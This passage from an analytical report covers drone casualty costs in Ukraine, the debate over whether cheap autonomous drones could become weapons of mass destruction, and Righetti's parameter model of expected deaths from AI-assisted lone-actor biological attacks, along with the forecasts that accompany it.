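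Giving units drones as a reward for success also concentrates supplies in the best units. Six of Brovdi's units ranked among the top 13 of 500 in September 2025, and critics say his forces have had more resources than others. His average cost per casualty may therefore be well below that of a typical Ukrainian unit, which would help explain Golubok's higher figure.

### What would carry over to other settings

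Drones now cause most Russian casualties. OSW puts their share at 70 to 80 percent of the killed and wounded, and *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026), from the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, attributes 60 percent of Russian losses to FPV drones alone. By late October 2026, Ukraine had attributed 302,000 Russian casualties that year to drones, according to ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026).

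These shares attribute each casualty to the weapon that struck the soldier, although other defences helped expose him to it. OSW notes that minefields and fortifications along more than 1,200 kilometres of front force Russian troops into small, dispersed groups, against which drones work especially well. A cost per casualty based only on the price of the drone leaves out the cost of those defences. In July 2026, 95 percent of the targets Brovdi's branch hit were near the front, at an average of 3.7 kilometres from the line of contact. Crews there consistently have enemy soldiers within a short flight and reconnaissance teams already watching them. An attacker without a front line, including one planning to attack a city, would have neither advantage.

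The low unit price depends on state supply. Ukraine can produce more than 8 million FPV drones a year, and OSW reports that its 2025 budget allocated about $18.5 billion to domestically made drones. That is nearly 200 times the $94 million implied by Brovdi's figure, though the budget also pays for long-range and reconnaissance aircraft and every other branch. A small group could buy a similar aircraft without that industry, but it would lack the trained pilots, the repair shops and the practice gained from thousands of sorties a day.

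The enemy's behaviour can lower or raise the cost per casualty. Russia's habit of sending infantry forward in small groups has given Ukrainian crews many targets, and a more cautious opponent would offer fewer. Russia has also been learning. Its drone forces grew from 86,000 people at the start of 2026 to 114,000 by May, by Brovdi's count in Kyiv Independent's *Russia 'ripping off' Ukraine's drone forces success, Unmanned Systems Forces commander says* (2026), and Bronk considers its defences against drones the best in the world. An attacker facing unprepared civilians would meet much less resistance at first, so hit rates could be higher in other settings than in this war, where both sides have had years to adapt.

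## Could cheap autonomous drones become weapons of mass destruction?

The number of trained crews limits how many piloted drones an army can fly at once. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has argued since 2015 that autonomous weapons would remove this limit. If a weapon can find and attack people without supervision, he reasons, a small group can launch as many as it can afford, and enough cheap ones could kill as many people as a nuclear weapon.

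Russell usually explains the point by comparing it to software. In an interview with Crowder (2017) for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, he observed that Google serves a billion customers without a billion employees, because its software repeats the same task and the company buys more hardware as demand grows. He thinks killing would scale the same way once machines made the decision.

Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone swarms, regards the drones' limited autonomy as the main constraint on how many can operate together. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms and the Riskiest Aspects* (2021), he says that no operator could follow 50 drones through a battle in which people are moving and hiding, whereas a security guard can watch 50 video feeds because almost nothing happens on them.

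Russell and Kallenborn both call large numbers of cheap autonomous drones weapons of mass destruction. Kallenborn notes that nuclear, biological and chemical weapons do great harm and are hard to control, as when the wind carries a gas the wrong way. He expects drone swarms to be hard to control too, because their errors could multiply. Russell worries more about attackers who keep control. He thinks these drones would be more useful than nuclear weapons because an attacker could choose victims by age or ethnicity and leave the land usable. He applies the label based on scale alone, so whether drones qualify depends largely on how many an attacker could get and at what price.

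### Where the numbers come from

The best-known figure comes from *Slaughterbots* (2017), a fictional short film initiated by Russell and funded by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. In the film, the head of an arms company demonstrates a tiny drone and announces that a $25 million order will buy enough of them to kill half a city. He does not give the city's population, the drones' failure rate or any cost beyond the order.

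Russell told Crowder that the drone was entirely computer-generated and that the sales pitch was the production company's idea. When Crowder asked whether the executive was exaggerating in claiming that almost nothing could stop the drones, Russell replied, "Of course, he would say that", but added that he knew of no effective countermeasures. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2022), Russell recalls that many of his colleagues in AI thought the presentation was real, which he takes as a sign of how far the technology had come by 2017. Their mistake is also a reason to be careful with the $25 million figure, since viewers who thought the executive was real could easily have believed his price as well.

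The other well-known figure comes from Russell's June 2023 evidence to the House of Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023). "I would imagine that they could cost as little as a landmine," he said, and put the current price of a landmine at about £6. He offered this as an analogy rather than a costing. A landmine has no motor, camera or computer. The small drones that Ukraine buys in the millions cost a few hundred dollars each, which is dozens of times as much. However, they are bigger than the devices Russell has in mind, and he was speaking of a future industry. The £6 is also only a unit price.

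Russell told the Lords that about 100 million AK-47 rifles are in non-government hands and that he would expect autonomous weapons to spread on a similar scale. The rifle's history shows that a cheap weapon can spread almost everywhere, but it is not evidence that autonomous weapons will be cheap.

| Figure | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| $25 million to kill half a city | Dialogue in a film |
| About £6 per weapon | Analogy with a landmine |
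| About 100 million weapons outside government hands | Analogy with the AK-47 |
| Tens of thousands or even millions launched at once | Inference from the definition of autonomy |
| Less than two years to develop | Russell's guess in 2017, assuming a wartime crash programme |

None of these figures comes from a budget, a tender or a trial, and Russell is fairly open about this. In his 2022 article, he wrote that very cheap mass production is "not hard to imagine" and called the scenario that followed speculative.

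### From a unit price to a death toll

Even an accurate unit price would give only one term of the accounting identity. The argument also depends on fixed costs being small or spread across a great many weapons, and on the success rate staying high as the number of weapons grows.

Autonomy removes some costs, such as pilots' training and pay, but adds others, such as writing and testing the software. Russell thought in 2017 that a good team of doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers could make the software work in a practical way, but that a miniature, mass-produced weapon would take considerably more effort. For a state that orders millions of weapons, this development cost adds little to the cost of each one, but for a small group it could exceed all its other spending. The comparison with Google applies here too, because an extra search costs Google very little only after it has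 paid for its data centres.

Failure rates are harder to dismiss than Russell suggests. He argues that a weapon that works 80 percent of the time is perfectly adequate by military standards, and that anyone worried about failure could send three instead of one. Sending three triples the spending, and it cuts the chance of total failure from 20 percent to less than 1 percent only if the devices fail independently. If a shared fault causes the failures, the chance stays at 20 percent. Identical machines running identical software are likely to share faults, and a defence that works against one may work against many.

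Kallenborn makes a related point about drones that attack the wrong people. Among 10,000 drones, even a very small error rate can produce many errors, and if the drones exchange information, one drone's mistake can spread to the others. He was thinking of the danger to civilians when a careful army uses such drones, but these errors could also make a deliberate attack fail.

Casualties per weapon would probably also fall as the attack grew, because ten times as many weapons sent to the same place will not find ten times as many people, especially once people know what is happening. A commenter on *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, argued that people under attack would mostly stay indoors and that the danger would pass quickly as the drones ran out of energy, but conceded that people would not take such precautions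 in peacetime. These precautions would therefore limit a long campaign much more than a first surprise attack, the case the film depicts.

### The exchange with Paul Scharre

The film's most prominent critic was Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He had led the working group behind the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons. CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017) contains the opening of his critique, which called the film effective propaganda but a miserable failure as an argument for a ban.

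He accepted that the technology existed. His objection was to four assumptions, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), an article that sides with him, quotes in full:

- Governments will mass-produce lethal micro-drones and use them as weapons of mass destruction.
- No effective defences exist.
- Governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can launch large-scale coordinated attacks.

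Scharre considered these "questionable, at best" and in some cases "completely fanciful".

The first assumption looks less far-fetched than it did in 2017, because Ukraine now mass-produces small armed drones, and Scharre's critics can cite that as a real example. But people pilot those drones, and Ukraine builds them to fight an army, so half of the assumption remains unsupported.

Scharre pointed out that the US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam and otherwise defeat small drones, and he thought chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. Wire can protect a building prepared in advance, but it does little for a crowd in the open. Russell told Crowder that the one laser weapon he knew of dealt with a single fairly large drone at a time, and that defenders using their own swarms would need to station them almost everywhere in advance. The war in Ukraine suggests that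 both men overstated their case. Defences there have stopped a large share of drones, at great expense, but never all of them. How a city without such defences would fare is a matter of judgement.

The third assumption matters most for cost. Russell expects autonomous weapons to leak from armies and arms markets as rifles and landmines have. That precedent is fair for a simple weapon that many states issue to ordinary soldiers, but weaker for one that governments guard closely, and nobody knows how closely they would guard a weapon that doesn't yet exist. Scharre thought it was already too late to stop terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, but he doubted that they would get military-grade ones in large numbers.

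Autonomy partly addresses the fourth objection, because autonomous machines are meant to do work that once needed many trained people. A group would still have to acquire a very large arsenal and keep it secret. Organisational problems of this kind defeated Aum Shinrikyo despite its money.

Russell replied to the critique point by point, together with Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. In the opening of his final response, excerpted in CNAS's *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), Scharre observed that people can agree on what is technically feasible and still disagree about what will happen, because much depends on politics and on how institutions react.

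Scharre (2018) described two recent attacks by non-state groups, one with 13 homemade drones on a Russian air base in Syria and one with three remote-controlled boats on an oil tanker in the Red Sea. He predicted larger attacks with more autonomy, but thought it unlikely that such groups would reach a scale that justified the term "weapons of mass destruction". Both sides expected small groups to use armed drones and the drones to become more autonomous, but they disagreed about whether a group that could launch 13 could ever launch tens of thousands.

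### Why Russell wants to ban mass production

Russell has conceded that autonomy does little for an attacker with only a few drones. "If you're making small quantities, you may as well pilot them yourself," he told Crowder in 2017. He said human pilots were still more effective, and autonomy became necessary only with tens of thousands of drones. In 2023 he told the Lords that Islamic State had converted civilian drones into weapons and could have continued to do so, but that autonomy would have offered no particular advantage at that scale. He did not think the group could have set up a factory to make millions of weapons.

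This is why he wants a treaty to cover physical weapons but not software. He thinks the software will inevitably spread and that trying to contain it is probably futile, whereas inspectors could detect a large factory. His model is the Chemical Weapons Convention. He argues that the recipes for chemical weapons are easy to find, but the convention keeps large quantities off the market, partly by requiring chemical companies to check who their customers are.

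Given that concession, the £6 figure depends on mass production for governments. A landmine's price reflects production in enormous numbers, so a drone could approach it only after governments had ordered millions. A small group could not reach that price by buying parts and would have to obtain finished weapons from an industry that states had created. The argument from low cost is therefore a prediction about what will happen if states build that industry. People often repeat it as a claim about what a terrorist could do now, which is much stronger and is contradicted by Russell's own evidence.

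The concession may also need updating. Russell assumed that human pilots would keep doing better in small operations, but jamming can cut the link between pilot and drone. Kallenborn noted in 2021 that this gives armies a reason to want autonomy regardless of fleet size, and Ukraine's work on automatic guidance supports his point. Such autonomy makes each drone harder to stop but does not by itself increase the number of drones anyone has.

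Choussat (2026), writing in the newsletter AI Frontiers, restated the case that small autonomous drones could serve as weapons of mass destruction and argued that most of the necessary technology already exists. Scharre had already accepted that point about the technology in 2017, so it does little to settle the dispute. Future prices and the range of likely attackers depend on how many such weapons governments order and how well they guard them, and the technology's existence is weak evidence about either.

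### Reported autonomous attacks

Reports of autonomous attacks on people are few and hard to interpret. The most cited concerns Libya in 2020. According to Russell's 2022 article, a 2021 UN report described Turkish-made Kargu drones that "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating fighters. It is unclear from this wording whether anyone died, and "remotely" could suggest a human operator. Russell reads the episode as an autonomous attack. He told the Lords that Turkey's ambassador had since denied the Kargu was ever autonomous, and that he himself had kept copies of the original advertisements, which claimed it was. The advertisements are good evidence of what the manufacturer once promised, but they don't show whether the drones were operating autonomously in Libya.

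*Autonomous Systems Wage War* quotes an officer in the Ukraine war as saying of his side's drones, "You set the target and they do the rest". If a person picks out one soldier or vehicle and the drone steers itself there, the person has selected the target, so the drone falls outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. If setting the target means naming an area or a type of vehicle, the drone may meet that definition. The difference is critical for scale because a drone that needs someone to choose each victim still requires human attention for every attack, though perhaps less than before.

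Two news reports from November 2026 suggest that armies have not gone much further. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story, cites activists who say that drones able to strike independently have been used in select instances but not widely. These activists want a treaty urgently and have no reason to understate the weapons' use, so their statement is fairly good evidence. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that humans remain in control, "albeit very remotely".

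Nobody has tested the central claim, that a small group could launch and direct thousands of weapons without a matching number of people. In Ukraine, both armies have strong reasons to replace drone pilots but still rely on them heavily after years of fighting. Russell told the Lords that autonomous weapons had arrived more slowly than most people in AI expected, and he attributed the delay partly to governments' caution.

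Drones can also kill civilians on a large scale without autonomy. NPR reports a UN finding that drones caused 80 percent of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026. These deaths are not evidence for Russell's mechanism, which requires removing the operator.

### What moved the diplomats

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons considered excessively injurious or indiscriminate. Concerns other than cost led to these talks. A 2013 UN report had warned that autonomous weapons might fail to distinguish civilians from combatants, and the campaign group Human Rights Watch had raised the possibility of a robot attacking children who were holding toy guns.

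Russell thinks this focus on accidents was a strategic mistake. When he addressed the CCW meeting in Geneva in 2015, he expected moral appeals to fail with governments that distrusted one another's morals, so he appealed to national self-interest, arguing that cheap weapons of mass destruction would be a disaster for the strongest states. By his own account, the talk made him very popular with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela, but not with the Americans and the British. He suspects that those two governments wanted to keep their military lead over anyone else who developed such weapons. He has also pointed to the American renunciation of biological weapons in 1969, but armies want autonomous weapons far more than they wanted biological ones.

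An open letter that July called for a ban, and 4,667 AI researchers and nearly 27,000 other people eventually signed it. Russell told the Lords that the letters he and his colleagues signed make the argument about scale. *We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly*, an article in The Conversation by one of the organisers, quotes a passage that instead stresses the danger of an arms race and the need for "meaningful human control". People could have signed for any of these reasons, so we can't tell from the number of signatures how many people were persuaded by the argument from cheapness.

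The film *Slaughterbots* premiered at the CCW meeting in November 2017. It drew millions of views, and stills from it gradually replaced pictures of the Terminator in news stories. It clearly changed how the public pictured the issue, but its effect on the delegates was less clear. The Russian ambassador angrily asked Russell why they were discussing science fiction, and said such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. The meeting agreed to continue talking. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, came to support a ban, but Russell does not say that the film was the reason.

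In its December 2023 report, *Proceed with Caution*, the Lords committee urged the British government, among other things, to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, ensure human control over them and lead by example in international talks. The call for a definition matches Russell's complaint in evidence that Britain defined autonomy so narrowly that it had renounced only weapons that might never exist. His warning about £6 weapons had less influence on these recommendations.

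The argument from cheapness led to one distinctive proposal, a treaty that would ban only autonomous weapons below a certain size. A small group of advocates and opponents of autonomous weapons considered it in late 2019 at the Boston home of the physicist Tegmark. Major powers could keep their autonomous submarines, tanks and aircraft, but nobody could legally make small anti-personnel weapons by the million. The precedent was the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned small exploding projectiles.

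Such a treaty makes sense if the danger is that the weapons are cheap and numerous, but little sense to anyone who believes that no machine, whatever its size, should decide to kill a person. Russell considered the compromise better than nothing, but he feared that it would normalise machines choosing whom to kill and that manufacturers would press for smaller and cheaper models.

The legal argument seems more likely to have affected what armies do. Russell told the Lords that American policymakers worried about violating the laws of war, above all by launching a weapon that could not distinguish civilians from combatants, and that this worry had helped to slow deployment. His testimony is notable because he thinks the emphasis on accuracy is misguided, but it is one witness's impression of private meetings.

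The Seventh Review Conference of the CCW, held in Geneva in November 2026, was supposed to decide whether to begin negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. The UN Secretary-General had set 2026 as the deadline for starting. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed negotiations, and midway through the conference the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the CCW works by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

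Løvold (2026) describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the draft text shrank over the last two days. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and his account of motives relies partly on corridor talk, but the news agencies report the same result. A proposed "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". Around two in the morning, the draft still included the word "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three both were gone. States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, without deciding whether it would be binding. The United States had proposed five years of discussion about voluntary guidelines.

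The drafts that Løvold quotes concern whether the conference should clarify, codify or add to existing humanitarian law. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, also presented the issue as one of law and morality. The full title of the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) calls on states to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force". Georgia Hinds, an ICRC legal adviser, told NPR that better technology could not fix the ethical problem of letting an algorithm decide who dies, an objection that applies regardless of what the weapons cost.

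Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that individuals and criminal groups could buy or even build some autonomous weapons. That is probably true of crude ones, as Scharre accepted in 2017. By Russell's reasoning, though, autonomy matters least for weapons that individuals build themselves, and the case for calling autonomous drones weapons of mass destruction still depends on someone mass-producing them. Russia and the United States, two of the states best able to mass-produce them, resisted binding rules.

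## How are expected deaths from AI-assisted biological attacks calculated?

The leading estimates for biological attacks give expected deaths per year. Unlike the argument about drones, which starts from a price, they leave out what the attackers spend, so they don't give a cost per casualty.

The most detailed public example is *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) by Luca Righetti of GovAI, a nonprofit that studies AI governance. Righetti considers "lone wolf epidemic terrorism", in which one person, or a group of up to five, engineers a virus without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. An outbreak counts as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years.

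This threat model leaves out states, larger groups such as Aum Shinrikyo, and weapons that do not spread from person to person. Righetti therefore suggests reading his result as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI systems of a given ability. It is a lower bound only if his figure for lone attackers isn't too high. He chose lone attackers partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, so AI could improve their chances the most.

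### The six parameters

The model is a longer version of the expected-harm formula:

expected deaths per year = people × share able to make a virus × share not stopped × share who try in a year × chance of an epidemic × deaths if one occurs

Righetti applies the calculation to three groups: people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science or engineering, and everyone else who could afford the equipment. He also rates the evidence for each parameter.

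| Parameter | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others | Main sources | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million | US statistics, scaled to the world | High |
| Able to make a known virus | 20% | 1% | 0.1% | Expert surveys, error rates in other skilled work | Low |
| Not stopped | 67% | 26% to 33% | 26% to 33% | Past plots, other crimes, expert survey | Medium |
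| Try in a given year | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million | Past cases, other rare violence, surveys | Low |
| Attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% | Literature, private talks with experts | Low |
| Deaths if it does | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | Natural epidemics | High |

To estimate the first parameter, Righetti took the number of relevant degrees that American universities award each year, multiplied it by the number of working-age cohorts, removed people who could not afford the equipment, and scaled the result to the world population. The model accounts for an attacker's wealth only when it filters out people who could not afford the equipment, and Righetti did not estimate how AI might change this filter.

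Laboratory ability is much harder to estimate, since he knew of no public experiment that had measured how well non-experts do such work. He found one earlier published estimate, in which 12 experts gave novices a 0 to 5 percent chance of success and highly skilled individuals a 55 to 75 percent chance. A forecasting survey implied about 1 percent for science graduates and 11 percent for biology PhDs. As a rough check, he also looked at how often people make mistakes in other demanding procedures, including surgery.

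A would-be attacker's ability depends on how long they keep trying. To estimate this, Righetti compared the time that terrorists had spent preparing past plots with survey forecasts, and checked the pattern against how long people stick with diets, gym memberships and New Year's resolutions. He concluded that about half of would-be attackers give up each time the required effort doubles. Of those who put in one month, about 32 percent would last for three months and 8 percent for a year. Most of the graduates who would succeed today are among the few who would persist for a year or more. To raise the overall success rate much, AI would therefore have to help people who would otherwise quit after three to six months.

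For the third parameter, Righetti used a database of 581 attempts by non-state actors to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Overall, 45 percent of the attempts succeeded, but lone actors seeking biological weapons succeeded in only 10 of 48. He compared these rates with those for assassination plots and high-value heists, and with studies of how often lone terrorists reveal their plans. He then raised the rate, reasoning that anyone capable of the laboratory work is probably more competent than the average plotter.

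The published tables label the row as the share "caught or otherwise stopped", but the calculations use the same numbers as the share who succeed. The figure for science graduates is 26 percent in one table, 33 percent in another and 50 percent in the text. The 26 and 33 percent figures could be the median and mean of a single range, but 50 percent could not easily be either.

Righetti wrote less about the chance of an epidemic because the subject is sensitive. He relied heavily on private conversations and gave little weight to his survey, in which respondents split into two camps. Outsiders can't check the 20 percent figure the way they can check the number of degrees.

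The final parameter is based on epidemics since 1600. Most of the sources he compared imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths, but a small chance of enormous epidemics accounts for much of that. Excluding events that kill more than 100 million people lowers the range to 0.4–1.1 million. He rates this evidence "high", which seems generous because it all comes from natural outbreaks, and nobody knows how closely a deliberate one would resemble them.

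### What changes when AI helps

Righetti estimated the effect of AI that crosses two thresholds. First, the AI must raise the share of science graduates who can make a known virus within three months by ten percentage points in a randomised trial. Second, it must help graduates produce attack plans that a panel of national security judges scores 7 out of 9. In an earlier study that used the same scale, teams with only the internet averaged 3.5.

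| | Baseline | Both thresholds crossed |
|---|---|---|
| People able to make a virus and avoid being stopped | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Annual probability of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

The brackets give 90 percent ranges. In a further scenario, AI also helps to discover new viruses, and expected deaths rise to about 50,000 a year. All these figures assume no added safeguards, because Righetti wanted to help companies and governments decide how much safeguards would be worth.

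To get the ranges, he had a computer draw a value for each parameter from its own range, multiply the values, and repeat this 100,000 times. The headline deaths are the medians of these simulations. Expected harm is strictly a mean, which is higher than the median when a few draws produce enormous numbers, so the 14,000 is more accurately called a middle estimate than an expected value. This difference is also why multiplying the published probability by the published deaths per epidemic gives nearly twice the published total.

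The number of capable people rises elevenfold, but the probability of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, because most of the people who become capable belong to groups that rarely attempt an attack. In the baseline, biology PhDs account for most of the likelihood of an attack, although science graduates outnumber them by more than a hundred to one.

The thresholds explain only part of the increase. The first is based on a trial with science graduates, whose success rate rises from 1 to 11 percent. Righetti judged that an AI system able to help them that much would also double the success rate of biology PhDs and raise everyone else's tenfold. He also doubled the share of graduates and others who try, because people may be more willing to attempt something they expect to achieve. The second threshold changes no numbers, because Righetti assumed that better planning would roughly cancel out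 the lower average competence of the people who now get that far.

The assumption about willingness matters because the model multiplies its parameters together. When Righetti raised only the graduates' laboratory success rate, to 10 percent, expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year. When he raised only the share of graduates who try, to one in a million, they stayed below 33,000. When he made both changes, they exceeded 100,000. A trial that measures ability could therefore find a large effect and still leave expected deaths largely uncertain, because it would not measure how many more people would try.

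### From 12,000 deaths to $100 billion

Righetti also expressed the 12,000 added deaths as a loss of about $100 billion a year. He multiplied them by $8.75 million, a value of a statistical life based on US government guidance, which gives $105 billion before rounding. The rounded total is roughly $8.3 million per death. This let him compare the loss with OpenAI's safety policy, which defines severe harm partly in money.

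The total depends heavily on the dollar value assigned to each death. Using the US Department of Transportation's figure of $14.2 million would value the same deaths at about $170 billion. Righetti also considered figures better suited to the whole world, including $3 million, which would give $36 billion.

These totals measure the value of the lives lost, not what an attacker would spend. Dividing the $100 billion by 12,000 just gives the value Righetti assigned to each death. The $100 billion is also not a forecast for any particular year. He estimated that no such epidemic would occur in about 99 years out of 100, and an epidemic that did occur would probably kill far more than 12,000 people. The total leaves out lost economic output, which he put at about $570,000 per death.

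### What other forecasters thought

Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, reviewed the model and supplied their own estimates. Their medians were similar to Righetti's but somewhat lower once AI was involved:

| | Righetti | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Annual probability, baseline | 0.15% | 0.1% |
| Annual probability, both thresholds crossed | 1.05% | 0.6% |
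| Expected deaths, baseline | 2,000 | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) |
| Expected deaths, both thresholds crossed | 14,000 | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

The estimates varied widely around the medians. For some parameters, one reviewer's 90 percent range did not overlap with another's. When AI crossed the thresholds, the six experts' median probability of an epidemic tripled from 0.2 to 0.6 percent, but their median for expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. Each figure is the median of a separate set of guesses, so the figures need not be consistent with each other, but the mismatch makes it hard to tell how much difference the experts thought AI would make.

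Righetti looked for experts with differing views, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies prediction methods, recommended the superforecasters without telling him their views. But all the reviewers read a draft of his reasoning before they answered, which he acknowledges may have anchored them to his numbers. Their agreement shows that informed people found his estimates reasonable after reading his argument, which is weaker support than if they had reached similar numbers independently.

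*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who had not seen Righetti's estimates. They estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The median expert estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI had matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

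These figures cover a different event from Righetti's, although they look similar. The survey's death threshold is ten times higher, and it counts epidemics caused by anyone, not just a lone attacker. In a later round of forecasting, the institute also stated that "human-caused" includes accidents. Ashish Jha, a former White House pandemic coordinator, told Axios in *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) that his greatest worry was an accidental release from a deliberate weapons programme, which Righetti's model does not include. The two projects also aren't independent, because Righetti helped write the survey and used its answers as evidence for several of his parameters.

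Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The researchers then tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had already done so by April 2025. The experts' 1.5 percent estimate of the risk assumed such an early success, but it isn't necessarily their estimate now that it has happened. An expert may also have imagined much faster progress in everything else when making the forecast, or might now decide that the test was easier than it looked.

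That seems to have happened with a different kind of evidence. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters how likely a similar outbreak was in 2028, also counting any that caused $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was again 0.3 percent, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 percent. After a trial found that AI had given novices no significant help with laboratory tasks, the median among those who answered again fell to 0.2 percent.

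The median expert in the 2025 survey put the risk at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a known virus, but at 0.4 percent if two protections were also in place. The protections would therefore remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. One was a legal duty on companies that sell synthetic genetic material to check customers and orders. The other was a set of measures to stop users from bypassing AI models' restrictions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, this second protection came with a requirement that the most advanced models be proprietary, so that nobody could download them and remove the safeguards. The 0.4 percent forecast assumes new laws in the major economies, so a company can't credit the reduction to its own safeguards alone.

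Forecasts like these may be the best evidence for some parameters, but it is unclear who should make them. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) thought specialists gave the most valid estimates but were scarce. They left open whether superforecasters can usefully judge how much an AI capability would help with a particular step in an attack, and used a cyberattack as their example.

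### Could more people do it?

Sceptics doubt that AI would make many more people capable of a biological attack, and that many of those people would want to carry one out. On capability, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the existing research and found it nascent, often speculative, and limited in its methods and transparency. As in the older debate about bioterrorism, the dispute is largely about tacit knowledge. Some of the experts Righetti interviewed thought that even someone with a biology PhD would struggle to reproduce work outside their specialty, while others thought that most novices could succeed with online courses. He came to think that the work is hard for non-experts but not out of reach.

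RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* argues that safety assessments overestimate tacit knowledge as a barrier. Its main example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. The case shows that a determined amateur can sometimes learn difficult laboratory work alone. But the researchers chose it because he succeeded, so it can't be used to estimate how many people tried something similar and failed, which Righetti's parameter requires. Chemistry may also be a poor guide to work with living material.

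Both sides could settle much of this by experiment. They have fewer ways to settle how many people would try.

### Would more people try?

Righetti estimated the rate of attempts in four ways, and the results for science graduates were extremely far apart:

| Method | Attempts per million people per year |
|---|---|
| Past cases involving biological weapons | About 0.01 |
| Comparison with other rare violence | About 0.1 |
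| People with extreme beliefs who act on them | 0.00002 to 0.01, as a lower bound |
| Forecasting survey | 0.01 to 100, as an upper bound |

For the first method, he used a database that recorded 13 people who had pursued biological agents between 1993 and 2024. A researcher who reviewed such cases judged that about two of the people with science degrees might have tried to start an epidemic if they could have. This is the most direct evidence, but it is a judgement about what two people might have done in different circumstances.

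Righetti thought epidemic terrorism was probably less than a tenth as common as mass shootings, serial killing or attempts to assassinate a US president. But because he suspected that public records miss many attempts, he assumed it was about as common as the assassination attempts, which he put at 32 per 400 million person-years. The US population accumulates that many person-years in less than two years, whereas the 32 attempts go back to the Second World War. He presumably meant a narrower group than the whole population, but he doesn't specify one in the comparison.

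The third method starts with the number of people who hold beliefs that might justify mass death, which he estimated partly from the sizes of online communities. He multiplied this number by the rate at which people with other extreme beliefs turn to violence. The survey produced the highest numbers, and he thought some of them came from respondents who had misunderstood the question.

Righetti used a rate of 0.03 per million for science graduates, with a 90 percent range from 0.003 to 0.3. An appendix that averages two of his methods gives one person in a billion, a thirtieth of the rate in the model. Expected deaths from each group are proportional to this rate, so a thirtyfold difference matters more than almost anything else in the calculation.

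People who think the rate is very low point out that most terrorists want attention for a cause, which they can get more easily with a bomb or a gun. An epidemic would also kill the attackers' own supporters. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists towards weapons that do not spread from person to person, and the recent pandemic does not seem to have made either group more interested in biological weapons. Between 1970 and 2019, biological attacks by terrorists killed nine people.

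Righetti replies that lone attackers may not behave like organisations. They have fewer allies to protect, and a few hold beliefs, such as apocalyptic ones, under which killing indiscriminately makes sense. Records also leave out plots people abandoned or the police never publicised. Some specialists told him that the number of people in the United States who set out to obtain one toxin each year was more than thirty times what public incidents suggest. Even so, almost all the experts he interviewed agreed that the motive is exceptionally rare.

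The two sides can draw opposite conclusions from the same history because it has two possible explanations. Few people may have tried to start epidemics because few want to, in which case AI will change little, or because it is too difficult, in which case the past rate is a poor guide to a future in which it is easier. The record of attempts can't show which explanation is right, since there would be very few attempts either way. Righetti compromises between them by doubling the rate for graduates, but no data support that particular number.

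Expected deaths also depend on whom AI would help. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes the average American mass shooter as a man in his mid-thirties with no particular expertise or resources. If AI made someone like him capable of a biological attack, it would help people who have already shown that they are willing to kill strangers. If it mainly helped trained biologists, it would help a small group, but one that Righetti thinks is ten times as likely as science graduates to attempt an attack. He cites Bruce Ivins, the anthrax researcher suspected of the 2001 letter attacks in the United States, as a reason to expect more attempts from people with expertise.

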